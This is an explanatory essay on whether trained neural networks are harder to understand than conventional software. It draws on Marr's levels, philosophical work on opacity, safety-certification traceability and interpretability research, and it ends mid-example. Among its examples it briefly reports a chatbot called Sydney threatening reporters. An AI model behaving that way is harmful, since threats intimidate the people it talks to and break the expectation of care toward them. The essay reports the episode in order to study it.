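# Are trained neural networks harder to understand than other software?

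## What it means to understand a program or a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts these weights until the program does its task well. Such networks translate text, recognise faces and run chatbots. Most other software consists of instructions that people, or increasingly AI systems, write as text. Many researchers say that nobody understands how trained networks work, and that this sets them apart from every other kind of program. Others disagree, for reasons that partly conflict. The disagreement arises partly because "understand" has several senses, which are easier to distinguish in a small example than in a chatbot.

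### Two spam filters

Suppose a company builds two filters to keep junk out of its staff's email. An engineer writes one as 40 rules, each of which tests for one thing and adds or subtracts points. For example, the phrase "wire transfer" adds 3 points, and a sender who is already in the recipient's address book subtracts 4. A message that reaches 5 points goes to the junk folder. These rules, written in a programming language, are the source code. A processor cannot execute source code directly, so another program, a compiler, translates it into machine instructions. Compilation usually removes the engineer's comments and many of the names, but the compiled program still applies the rules. Conventional software is anything that people or AI systems wrote as source code.

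The other filter is a small neural network. It turns each email into 500 numbers, one for each of 500 common words: 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. Eight "hidden units" receive these numbers. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products and one further weight, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A last unit combines the eight results and squeezes the total into a value p between 0 and 1, which the company reads as the probability of spam. In symbols:

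h_j = max(0, w_j1·x_1 + … + w_j500·x_500 + b_j), for each hidden unit j from 1 to 8

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = v_1·h_1 + … + v_8·h_8 + c

The network has 4,017 weights. The source code for the arithmetic takes perhaps a dozen lines, none of which refer to spam. With different weights, the same code could sort restaurant reviews.

A training program sets the weights automatically. The engineer collects, say, 10,000 emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and the program gives every weight a random starting value. A number called the random seed fixes these values and the order of the emails. The program then takes 32 emails, computes p for each, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. For a message that is spam, a common choice of loss is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. A method called backpropagation works out how the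 loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and the program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this procedure with the next 32 emails, and the engineer stops it after some thousands of these steps. The process from random values to the stop is a training run, and a copy of the weights from any one moment of it is a checkpoint. The weights no longer change once the filter is used on new mail, and running it on a message is called inference.

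According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not normally decide the values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem.

### Mechanism, algorithm and prediction

A person might want to know either filter's mechanism, meaning which operations it performs, on what numbers, and in what order. The engineer knows this for both. An email that contains 60 of the 500 words takes about 500 additions and a handful of multiplications, which someone with a printout of the weights could do by hand in an afternoon. A larger network's arithmetic could also be done by hand, but it would take longer. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls deep networks "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, because anyone who has the weights can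 inspect all of them, even if there are billions.

Another kind of understanding is knowing the algorithm, which here means a description of the steps a system takes and of what the quantities in those steps stand for. For the written filter, it is a checklist with points. For the trained filter, it might be that hidden unit 3 responds to words about money when words about urgency accompany them, and that unit 6 cancels that response in messages about meetings. A list of the trained filter's additions does not give its algorithm, just as a list of transistor switchings would not give the checklist. A description of the algorithm may or may not exist for these 4,017 weights, but the training program did not supply one, and the raw list of weights does not make it easy to find. An engineer could put the eight hidden units, each with its own weights, in any of 40,320 orders and get the same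 verdicts from a file that looks different. Zednik adds that many deep networks develop representations of abstract properties that do not correspond neatly to individual weights, in which case knowing the representations explains more than knowing the weights would.

Being able to predict a program's output is different from knowing its mechanism or its algorithm. A short program that computes the ten-trillionth digit of pi has a known mechanism and a known algorithm, but its programmer still has to run it, or something like it, to learn the digit. An employee who has watched the trained filter for a month may guess most of its verdicts correctly without having heard of weights. Someone who says "we know exactly how it works" and someone who says "nobody knows how it works" may both be right about the same filter, if one means the mechanism and the other means the algorithm.

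### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr gave this separation its standard form in *Vision* (1982), using the example of a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level is what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The middle level is how the machine adds, which includes its representation of numbers (Arabic numerals, say) and its algorithm (add the smallest digits first and carry). The lowest level is the physical implementation, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors.

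Marr held that understanding an information-processing device completely requires understanding it at all three levels, and that the levels constrain each other only loosely. The idea that software can be hard to understand is not new, since Marr listed "a large computer program" with a gas, the nervous system and a developing embryo as things that need explanations at several levels. Nobody derives the temperature of a gas, for example, by writing one equation per particle.

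On this scheme, the engineer understands the written filter at every level. For the trained filter, the engineer understands the implementation and has a fairly clear idea of the purpose, but doesn't know the algorithm, which is the middle level. The purpose of both filters is less clear than the cash register's, because no short list of conditions defines spam the way Marr's four define addition. That is much of the reason for training a filter at all.

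The middle level matters even when the verdicts are good. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Two filters that agree on every ordinary message may disagree on an unusual one. Zednik retells a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect the weather. Its answers were correct, but it would have mistaken an enemy tank photographed in sunshine for a friendly one.

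### Three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) adapts Marr's scheme to large scientific software and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

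The written filter starts out functionally transparent but may not stay that way. Somebody might add an exception because one supplier's invoices keep landing in the junk folder, and somebody else might add an exception to that exception when spammers imitate the supplier. Creel calls such local, unprincipled fixes kludges, and argues from the example of climate models that enough of them can leave competent programmers unsure what algorithm their own code carries out. For the trained filter, functional transparency has to be judged separately for two algorithms. The engineer knows the algorithm that did the training, but nobody has written down the algorithm that training produced.

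The written filter is structurally transparent because the engineer can point to the lines for rule 17 and show how they add its points to the total. The trained filter is a harder case, and philosophers describe it differently. Creel allows that in a smaller network one can trace every unit's response to an input and, in this sense, know how the code realises the algorithm, though the trace leaves unclear how much each unit contributed or why the answer was right. Duede denies that networks have any structural transparency, arguing that nobody can see how weights realise an algorithm that nobody has identified. Duede's reading seems better for anything beyond a toy network, since it is odd to speak of knowing how a file of weights realises an algorithm if one cannot say what the algorithm is.

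Run transparency concerns what happens on a particular run of a program, including accidents and the effects of its surroundings. Creel's example is the balloon-borne telescope. Cosmic rays can flip bits in its electronics and corrupt its data, and studying the source code would not reveal the fault. Either spam filter could be corrupted in the same way, or could receive a message in a character set its author did not anticipate. The trained filter also relies on rounded arithmetic, and the rounding can differ between machines. Creel also counts some knowledge of training data as run transparency. When Google researchers generated images to show what a classifier associated with "dumbbell", the images showed forearms and biceps attached to the dumbbells, presumably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting them. Counting this as run transparency is a little awkward,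 because the run that produced the network is separate from the run that labels a picture.

### Opacity of training and opacity of inference

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot explain, by inspecting it, why in general it gives the output it does for an input. It calls a network training-opaque when experts cannot explain how its weights resulted from its training data.

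Søgaard then looks for the cause of each kind of opacity. Writers have blamed five properties of deep networks: their size, their use of continuous quantities, their nonlinearity, hidden units with no assigned meaning, and training on small batches in a particular order. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a simple model that everyone finds transparent and checking whether the model becomes opaque. One such model is Naive Bayes, which can classify email as spam by counting how often each word occurs in junk and in ordinary mail. With a million weights it becomes inference-opaque, because no one can hold that many considerations in mind, but it doesn't become training-opaque, because each weight is still a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the emails in any order. Order-sensitive training makes a model training-opaque but not inference-opaque. Even a network with two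 weights is training-opaque, because thousands of examples have adjusted each weight in a sequence that nobody recorded. Søgaard concludes that size alone accounts for inference-opacity, and order-sensitive training for training-opacity. He also offers what he calls a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque.

The trained spam filter is therefore clearly training-opaque, but with 4,017 weights it falls somewhere between transparent and opaque at inference. An expert would not see the reason for its verdicts at a glance but might well work it out in a month, and the phrase "upon inspection" sets no time limit. The written filter was not trained, so training opacity does not apply to it. It is transparent at inference because it has only 40 rules, and would not be if it had 400,000 nested ones. Søgaard makes the same point about decision trees with thousands or millions of if-else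 statements, and denies that either kind of opacity is unique to neural networks.

That denial conflicts with the view of the philosopher Florian Boge, who in 2022 distinguished opacity about how a network changes in response to data from opacity about what it has learned, and held that the latter occurs only in deep networks. Gim (2026), in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, uses Boge's distinction to argue that many current explanation methods make the computation more visible but leave the learned structure largely unresolved. Søgaard's test also has a weakness, because two systems of equal size may both be too big to take in while only one can be studied piece by piece. Søgaard grants that each word's weight in a huge Naive Bayes model can still be examined in isolation, but a network's weights act through one another.

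### What "uniquely hard" could mean

On all these accounts, opacity depends on the person as well as the machine. Under the definition that Zednik borrows from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a system is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements relevant to explaining it. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, examined whether this definition explains the difficulties that working scientists describe when they call machine learning opaque, and found that it does so only partly. Some of the difficulties, such as predicting outputs, also have other causes, including the present lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Beisbart leaves open whether "opacity" should be an umbrella term for all these difficulties or the name of one central problem. Using it as an umbrella term can mislead when comparing machine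 learning with conventional software, because someone can show that programs share one of the difficulties and appear to have shown that they share them all.

Calling trained networks *uniquely* hard to understand may mean that they differ in kind from conventional programs because they lack something every such program has, such as an author who had an algorithm in mind. Or it may mean that they differ in degree, and present more of the same difficulty. The usual explanation combines the two claims. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, says AI systems are opaque because they are very complex and because they are trained instead of programmed. Complexity is a matter of degree, and a large operating system is also very complex. Training looks like a difference in kind, but such a difference need not make a system harder to understand. The 4,017-weight filter,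 for example, may well be easier to work out than the operating system.

A system could also be hard to understand in principle or only in practice. Humphreys's "essential" opacity applies when a person cannot know the relevant elements, but Zednik points out that this impossibility is practical. It depends on limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce it. A claim that networks are hard to understand in principle would have to be stronger, for example that no description much shorter than a network's weights could explain what the network does. That may be true of some networks, but the same is true of a conventional program that consists mostly of a long table of arbitrary entries.

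The field is split between three views. Some people think trained networks pose a new kind of problem, because training produces an algorithm that nobody designed or wrote down. Others think people already understand networks, because people built the architecture, the training procedure and the arithmetic. A third group agrees that nobody fully understands a large network but does not think this is special, because nobody fully understands a large conventional program either.

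## The case that trained networks are a new kind of problem

The view that trained networks pose a new kind of problem rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. People write the training procedure.
2. The procedure then finds the weights, without anyone deciding their values.
3. The weights determine which algorithm the finished network carries out, so nobody chose that algorithm.
4. Nobody can look the algorithm up, and anyone who wants to know it has to discover it by studying the network.

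This reasoning does not apply to conventional programs, because an author, human or AI, wrote the algorithm down before the program first ran. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), written for general readers, made the comparison with Microsoft Word, which "does precisely what it's engineered to do". "Precisely" may overstate it, but Word's engineers do have its instructions in writing.

### Short training code, millions of weights

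Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students on deep learning courses learn to understand them. Training then sets millions of weights, which determine how the network recognises objects. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog, or how a similar one picks a move in the board game Go. They had every weight, but lacked an "intermediate language" that would let a programmer describe how the network works well enough to build an equally powerful one without training.

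Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a system requires a compact description of it, which some systems may not have. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go seems to have no equivalent, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve play. Recognising objects is similar, because the world is full of arbitrary detail. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not make sense of even the shrunken networks.

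This part of their case is more about the task than the training. A hand-written program that knew as much about balloons as an adult does would need the same facts about foil and clowns, and might be no shorter. An encyclopaedia is also hard to compress, but a reader can look up balloons in it, whereas a file of weights has no index.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful about compact descriptions. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to find the algorithms a trained network uses by examining its weights and internal activity. They argue that a network can handle new inputs only to the extent that it has picked up regularities in its training data, and that these regularities make a shorter description possible. They separately conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such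 networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say the field could not succeed if it were false. Both pairs of writers may be right about different parts of the same network. English past tenses, for example, follow one rule for most verbs and a list of exceptions for the rest, and a network that has learned them may contain something like both the rule and the list.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use Marr's levels, and say that what people don't know about a trained network is its algorithm. They call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. Networks are man-made and mathematical, yet researchers study them by experiment and explain what they observe by positing hidden "features", much as physicists posited subatomic particles. People can read source code without such a conjecture, because the programmer had to state the algorithm in a language that people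 can learn.

The usual metaphor for training is growth. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". A gardener supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape and would struggle to explain it afterwards. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg made the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), asking of a plant that someone has watered and weeded, "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares described training to Mounk as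 a machine that turns trillions of knobs, trillions of times. People wrote the instructions for that machine, he said, but "the AI is the tuned numbers."

Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, has mixed feelings about the metaphor, which he has used himself, because it does not convey what people fail to understand. He distinguishes between being unable to say with confidence which abilities a language model will acquire as it learns to predict the next word and not knowing, without investigation, which weights produce which behaviour. His own analogy is a contraption of cogs and levers that people adjust until it emits the right pattern of exhaust fumes, and then discover, to their surprise, that it can drive. The gardening metaphor also misleads by making networks sound at least as hard to study as plants. Engineers can read every value in a network, or copy the network, change one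 weight and resume training from the same point, while no gardener can do the equivalent with the cells of a tomato plant.

### What source code carries that weights lack

In the written spam filter from the previous section, one rule might look like this:

`if sender in address_book: points = points - 4   # was 3; replies to the sales team went missing`

A reader can see from the names what the rule is about, and the comment gives a reason for the number that they could not infer from the number alone. Programmers also divide source code into modules, named units with stated inputs and outputs. If the address-book module returns only a yes or a no, an engineer looking for a fault in the scoring can ignore the rest of the module.

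The nearest equivalent in the trained filter is a weight such as −0.0417, which connects word 212 to hidden unit 3. Word 212 has a name because the engineer chose the 500 words. Hidden unit 3 has no name or comment to explain it. It also has no boundary, since it receives all 500 inputs and its output mixes with those of the other seven units. In a network with many layers, only the inputs and outputs have names.

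According to Soares, when conventional software misbehaves, its makers can usually trace the fault to a line of code, or to an interaction between parts that they had not understood, and fix it. In the case of the Y2K bug, programmers had saved effort by storing years as two digits, which made 2000 look the same as 1900, and other programmers changed the code before the date arrived. But when a chatbot known as Sydney threatened reporters, nobody could find a line of code that caused the threats and change it.

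Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on their book's website. They write that the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained the exact meaning of every number the program contained or generated. They cite no evidence for this, and their argument doesn't need so strong a claim. Knowing what a number means also doesn't explain why it works well. An engineer may know that 3.2 is the value a chess program gives to a bishop without knowing why 3.2 wins more games than 3.1.

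The same page describes a successful repair of a network. In late 2024 a language model, like others at the time, wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Researchers at the independent lab Transluce looked at which of its internal numbers were most active as it did so, and found several that they had previously associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the numbers for dates and Bible verses, the model ranked the two correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the repair, but the page adds that it would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. That comparison is unfair, because no five-line program can hold a conversation, and a conventional program closer in size to the model would also be hard to repair.

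Some versions of this argument overstate the role of human design in conventional software. Amodei writes that an ordinary program does something, such as letting a customer tip a delivery driver, because a human specifically programmed it in. But programs also have bugs, which nobody programmed in on purpose, and AI systems write some source code that no person has read. No human chose the algorithm in that code, though anyone can still open the file and read its names, comments and modules. The argument would be more defensible if it relied on conventional software having readable source code rather than a human author.

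One objection even to this version is that networks do have source code, namely their training data. In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, proposed that neural networks were a new kind of software, "Software 2.0". Boykis (2017), in *Data ex machina*, quotes his description of it as written in weights, a language no human writes in because typical networks have millions of them. In a passage that Willison (2022) reproduces, Karpathy compares training to compiling, with the dataset and architecture as the source code and the finished network as the binary, the compiler's output.

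The comparison describes developers' daily work well, since they largely collect and clean data, but it is less useful for showing where to look for an explanation. A compiler translates instructions for how to do something, and each machine instruction comes from an identifiable part of the text. The 10,000 labelled emails contain only the answers the filter should give. Each email may have slightly changed every weight, and someone could read them all and still not know what hidden unit 3 responds to.

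### Tracing requirements in safety certification

In aviation and car-making, engineers are formally required to document why each part of a program is there. The main standards are DO-178C for airborne software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain how engineers do this and what changes when the program is a neural network.

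Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. This high-level requirement is too vague to program from, so engineers break it into low-level requirements, which DO-178C defines as precise enough for a programmer to write the source code without further information. One might be to read the altimeter ten times a second, and another to treat the gear as up unless all three locks indicate that it is down. The engineers also choose the software architecture, meaning the components and how they connect. The programmer then writes a comment, called a trace, above the function that checks the locks, giving the number of the requirement it implements, such as REQ_123.

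Assessors use traces in both directions. If nobody can name a requirement for a piece of code, the code may be unnecessary or do something nobody wanted. If a requirement has no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it. Writing a trace requires someone to think about why the code is there, though it doesn't prove that the code is right.

Aravantinos and Diehl find that a network built to recognise obstacles in city streets still has a high-level requirement and a program that runs, but lacks the low-level requirements and most of the architecture. Nobody can break "recognise obstacles" into steps precise enough to program from. If engineers could do that, they could write the code by hand. In computer vision they tried for decades, and networks that found their own way of dividing up the problem then outperformed their programs. The tests of individual components also disappear, because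 they checked the low-level requirements. Tests of the whole program remain, but nobody can expect a network to pass all of them.

Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with the training data, architecture and training settings, from which the network is derived. Tracing each training image to the requirement achieves little, because every image shows a city street, so every trace would be the same. They therefore propose an additional document that divides the domain into situations, such as roundabouts and one-way streets, so that engineers can justify each image and notice missing situations. An anonymous reviewer for SAFECOMP 2019, which rejected the paper, replied that this gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirement.

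The weights are harder to trace. Software could automatically link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but Aravantinos and Diehl consider this useless in practice, because a reviewer would understand neither the weight nor its connection to the examples. They suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Developers reach a good network by trial and error, so they should link each version to the one before it and to a score that shows an improvement. This record would show that version 12 scored better than version 11, but not what either one does. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could also cheat by submitting only the last version and claiming to have found it on the first attempt.

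This is good evidence that nobody can look up a network's algorithm, since it comes from engineers who had a practical reason to look. But Aravantinos and Diehl blame the functions for which it makes sense to use networks, which nobody knows how to divide into steps, rather than networks as such. A network trained to add two numbers would have precise low-level requirements, though its weights would still not be traceable to them. To detect obstacles in city streets, engineers in 2018 had to choose between a hand-written program they could trace and a network that worked better.

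### Whether labels make a system understandable

The main reply to this case is that names and comments give a false sense of understanding. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) applies this reply to AI systems built from logic or probability, which many researchers consider much easier to interpret than networks.

His example is a small diagram of causes and effects, the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. The season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a garden sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. With numbers attached, a computer can use the diagram to work out, for example, how likely it is that the sprinkler was on if the pavement is slippery. The diagram looks perfectly clear, but the calculation doesn't use the words "season" and "sprinkler", and would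 run the same way if someone replaced them with random strings. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, and how these affect sleep.

Wentworth argues that interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, and that a label doesn't make that connection. Someone who finds a unit in a network that seems to respond to trees has to check whether it does so reliably, including for unusual trees. A variable labelled "tree" in a probability model needs the same check, but people may forget to make it because of the label. Wentworth even suggests that people are lucky that networks are winning, since nobody can mistake them for something understood.

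The point also applies to conventional software. If the written spam filter has a variable called `known_sender`, a reader will assume it is true when the recipient knows the sender, but it may only compare the displayed name, which any spammer can forge. Many ordinary bugs are gaps between what a name suggests and what the program computes.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that the number of parts matters as well. If one method solves a problem with 5 unlabelled numbers and a network needs 5,000, the first is obviously easier to interpret. With a trillion numbers against a quadrillion, the first may still be easier in some literal sense, but nobody will understand either. The commenter concludes that Wentworth should have claimed only that other systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". This fits Søgaard's finding that size alone can make a model opaque at inference.

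The objection succeeds for the sprinkler diagram. Someone who had a few years of data, with random strings for variable names, would notice that one variable takes four values in a fixed order, each for about three months, and would soon recognize it as the season. The objection is weaker for a probability model large enough to do what a modern network does, and nobody has a small one that can.

Wentworth also underestimates how useful even a wrong label can be. The name `known_sender` gives an engineer a specific hypothesis, which takes a few minutes to test against the code. For hidden unit 3, the engineer has to come up with the hypothesis first, and the right one may involve a category that has no name. Labels are therefore evidence, though they may mislead, and a trained network has them only for its inputs and outputs.

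### Linear models and the missing premise

Zachary Lipton raises a related doubt about a still simpler kind of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a linear spam filter would have one weight for each word and no hidden units. Many people treat it as the standard example of an interpretable model. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that whether it deserves this reputation depends on which of three things people mean:

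- *Simulatability* means that a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with very many inputs fails this test, and a compact network may do better.
- *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Linear models often need elaborately prepared inputs to match a network's accuracy, and these may mean little to anyone. Even with plain inputs, the weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.
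- *Algorithmic transparency* means understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it will always arrive at one best solution. Linear models have this property and deep networks do not.

Lillicrap and Kording take the training code to be the part that people "undeniably understand". Lipton writes that people do not understand how the methods for training deep networks work and cannot guarantee in advance that those methods will succeed on a new problem. Both can be true, because a person can follow every line of a training procedure without knowing why it produces a useful network. But then people do not fully understand the training procedure either, so the contrast between clear code and obscure weights is less sharp than it looks.

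Linear models also show that the argument at the head of this section is missing a premise. Their weights come from training too, and nobody chose them. Yet we know what algorithm a trained linear spam filter uses, because its architecture only lets it add up the weights of the words in the message and compare the total with a threshold. Training hides an algorithm only when the architecture leaves many algorithms open, as it does once there are hidden units whose role nobody has fixed in advance. The argument therefore needs the added premise that people chose an architecture flexible enough to run a vast range of algorithms, and that training selected one without leaving a record of which. With that addition, it holds for the 4,017-weight filter, and much more strongly for a language model.

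### Whether the lack of understanding is unprecedented

Amodei also claims that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but people have often used things before they could explain them.

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) uses the title phrase for what people take on when they accept answers that work without finding out why. The best-known cases are in medicine. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, says that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain dates the discovery of aspirin to 1897 and the explanation of how it works to 1995, so by his dates doctors gave it to patients for almost a century without knowing how it worked. Drug companies often find a drug by trying substances on mice, then run trials on people, and may never learn the mechanism. He argues that machine learning also produces answers first and explanations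 later.

Machines are a weaker precedent. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines from 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of what limits the efficiency of such engines until 1824. Newcomen lacked some of the physics, but he could have explained how his engine was organised and what every valve and piston was for.

Drugs also differ from networks in what is unknown about them. Chemists know the structure of modafinil but not what it does in the brain, which nobody built. With a network, the makers don't understand the workings of the thing they made. If Amodei's statement is read narrowly, as a claim about artefacts whose own makers cannot explain their internal workings, then neither aspirin nor the steam engine is a counterexample.

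Selective breeding is a counterexample to the claim that trained networks are a new kind of problem. For thousands of years people bred wheat, dogs and yeast by keeping whichever did best, without knowing about genes. The results depended on human choices, but no human designed their inner workings and nobody could explain them. Nearly the same is true of trained networks, and proponents of the claim invite the comparison whenever they say that networks are grown. Amodei partly concedes this in a footnote listing systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, human evolution and cellular automata. A cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a simple rule, can be a very short conventional program. It is a poor parallel for a network, though, because its algorithm is completely known and only its long-run behaviour is hard to predict.

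"Unprecedented" is therefore too strong, unless "technology" excludes living things. A better-supported claim is that people in computing were used to having written instructions for what they built, and now, like breeders, they also make things whose workings nobody wrote down. Zittrain emphasizes that trial and error used to produce unexplained answers mainly in fields such as drug discovery, and that machine learning extends this to a seemingly unlimited number of other fields.

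Zittrain also points out that when people don't know how a system works, they find it hard to predict how it will handle unusual situations, especially ones that an attacker has constructed. Students at MIT altered the pixels of a cat photograph without visibly changing it, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a plastic turtle that the system classified as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain argues that a system with a recognisable theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or would at least be fooled in the ways that people are. It's doubtful that it would be harder to fool, because rule-based systems can be easy to fool too. A spammer who writes "w1re transfer", for example, gets past the written filter's rule about wire transfers. But the engineer who wrote that rule could have predicted the trick by reading it, whereas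 nobody could have predicted the guacamole error by reading the classifier's weights.

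## The case that networks are understood because people built them

Engineers can normally explain a machine they designed, and people designed every neural network. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) make the most forceful version of this argument in their Radboud University preprint, *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They call the opposing view "mysterianism", a term from the philosophy of mind for the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They think it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply this idea to engineered systems by claiming that nobody knows how neural networks work or that they are black boxes that are hard to open.

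### What the builders know

According to the preprint, people know three things about any network: its structure, because they chose it; its purpose; and the mathematical function they want it to approximate, meaning which outputs should go with which inputs. The engineer knows all three about the trained spam filter, as do the makers of the largest chatbot about their network.

Networks still surprise their makers, but Guest and colleagues reply that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways that people can't predict or control, and that experts understand them anyway. One of their examples is the double pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of another rod. Two angles and two speeds describe its state at any moment, and its equations of motion fit on a page. Physicists are considered to understand it even though two releases from almost the same position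 soon lead to very different motions.

They also deny that size makes a network mysterious. The last unit of the trained spam filter performs logistic regression, an old statistical method that squeezes a weighted sum into a probability. Every other unit does something similar. They ask, if people understand one unit, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

Guest and colleagues hold that networks, like databases, only house data, and that people are puzzled by the data and the world that produced it. A library, for example, can keep its documents on paper or digitise them and let readers search them with a query language such as SQL. A scholar wants to understand the documents, not the paper or the SQL. Daniela Tafani, who paraphrased the preprint for an Italian mailing list, adds that fitting a model to data doesn't explain the data, whether the model is one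 logistic regression or a billion of them, and that scientists have to supply a theory.

Guest and colleagues argue that the view that networks are not understood is popular because it helps sell AI. They say that "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and that people have co-opted it to sell the product through mystification. A system that nobody can explain does sound more like a mind than one that multiplies matrices, and its maker has an excuse when it goes wrong. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds marketing at the start of the field, saying that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a grant proposal because he needed a label that would cover diverse problems and appeal to a funder.

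Vannacci (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* about intelligence. Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands the mechanisms of the human mind, but that people designed and built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without crediting them with intelligence, but concedes that a model's complexity makes it difficult to retrace the steps behind an output.

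### What purpose and mechanism leave open

Alon Zakai, a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation, replied to the preprint in June 2026. Zakai accepts that people know a network's purpose and its implementation, the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, and agrees that this is a real and important kind of understanding. People don't know the middle level, the algorithm.

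Zakai's example is a conventional chess engine, written by people. Its purpose is to pick good moves, and its implementation is some C++ or Python code and the processor that runs it. Its algorithm might, for example, look up positions in a stored list, or calculate some number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions, counting a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5.

Suppose someone wants to beat this engine. Knowing that it plays chess wouldn't help, and neither would sitting at the computer that runs it. Knowing that it calculates only three moves ahead would help a great deal, because the player could then prepare threats that take four. If the engine only looks up memorised positions, the player can win by making odd moves until the game reaches a position that isn't on the list. Even a player who had the source code would search it for facts like these.

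When engineers train a network to play chess, they supply positions and good answers. They don't tell it whether to memorise or calculate, or how far ahead to look, so someone has to investigate the finished network to find out. Zakai gives an example with higher stakes, an app that counts carbohydrates for people with diabetes. Its purpose is obvious, but a careful user would want to know whether it relies on figures that experts have checked and whether it allows for nutrients that interfere with one another.

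The same gap weakens Vannacci's claim that next-word prediction is a sufficient explanation. Quanta Magazine points out that the values of a language model's weights determine whether it produces gibberish or fluent text. Engineers optimise both kinds of model for next-word prediction, so the principle cannot explain why one kind writes fluently.

### One unit and many

Zakai answers the question about hundreds or thousands of units by saying that a single unit can carry out very few algorithms, while enough units together can carry out any algorithm. A small spam filter can show why the number of units matters.

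Suppose genuine emails about passwords all come from the company's help desk and quote a ticket number, so they contain both "password" and "ticket". Phishing emails contain "password" without "ticket", raffle scams contain "ticket" without "password", and ordinary mail contains neither. So a message is spam if it contains exactly one of the two words. Let x_1 be 1 if "password" occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and define x_2 the same way for "ticket".

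A logistic regression computes z = a·x_1 + b·x_2 + c and classifies a message as spam when z > 0. To pass ordinary mail, it needs c < 0. To catch both kinds of spam, it needs a + c > 0 and b + c > 0. Adding these two inequalities gives a + b + 2c > 0, so a + b + c > −c, which is positive. But a + b + c is the value of z for a help-desk message, so any weights that pass ordinary mail and catch both kinds of spam will also send help-desk messages to the junk folder.

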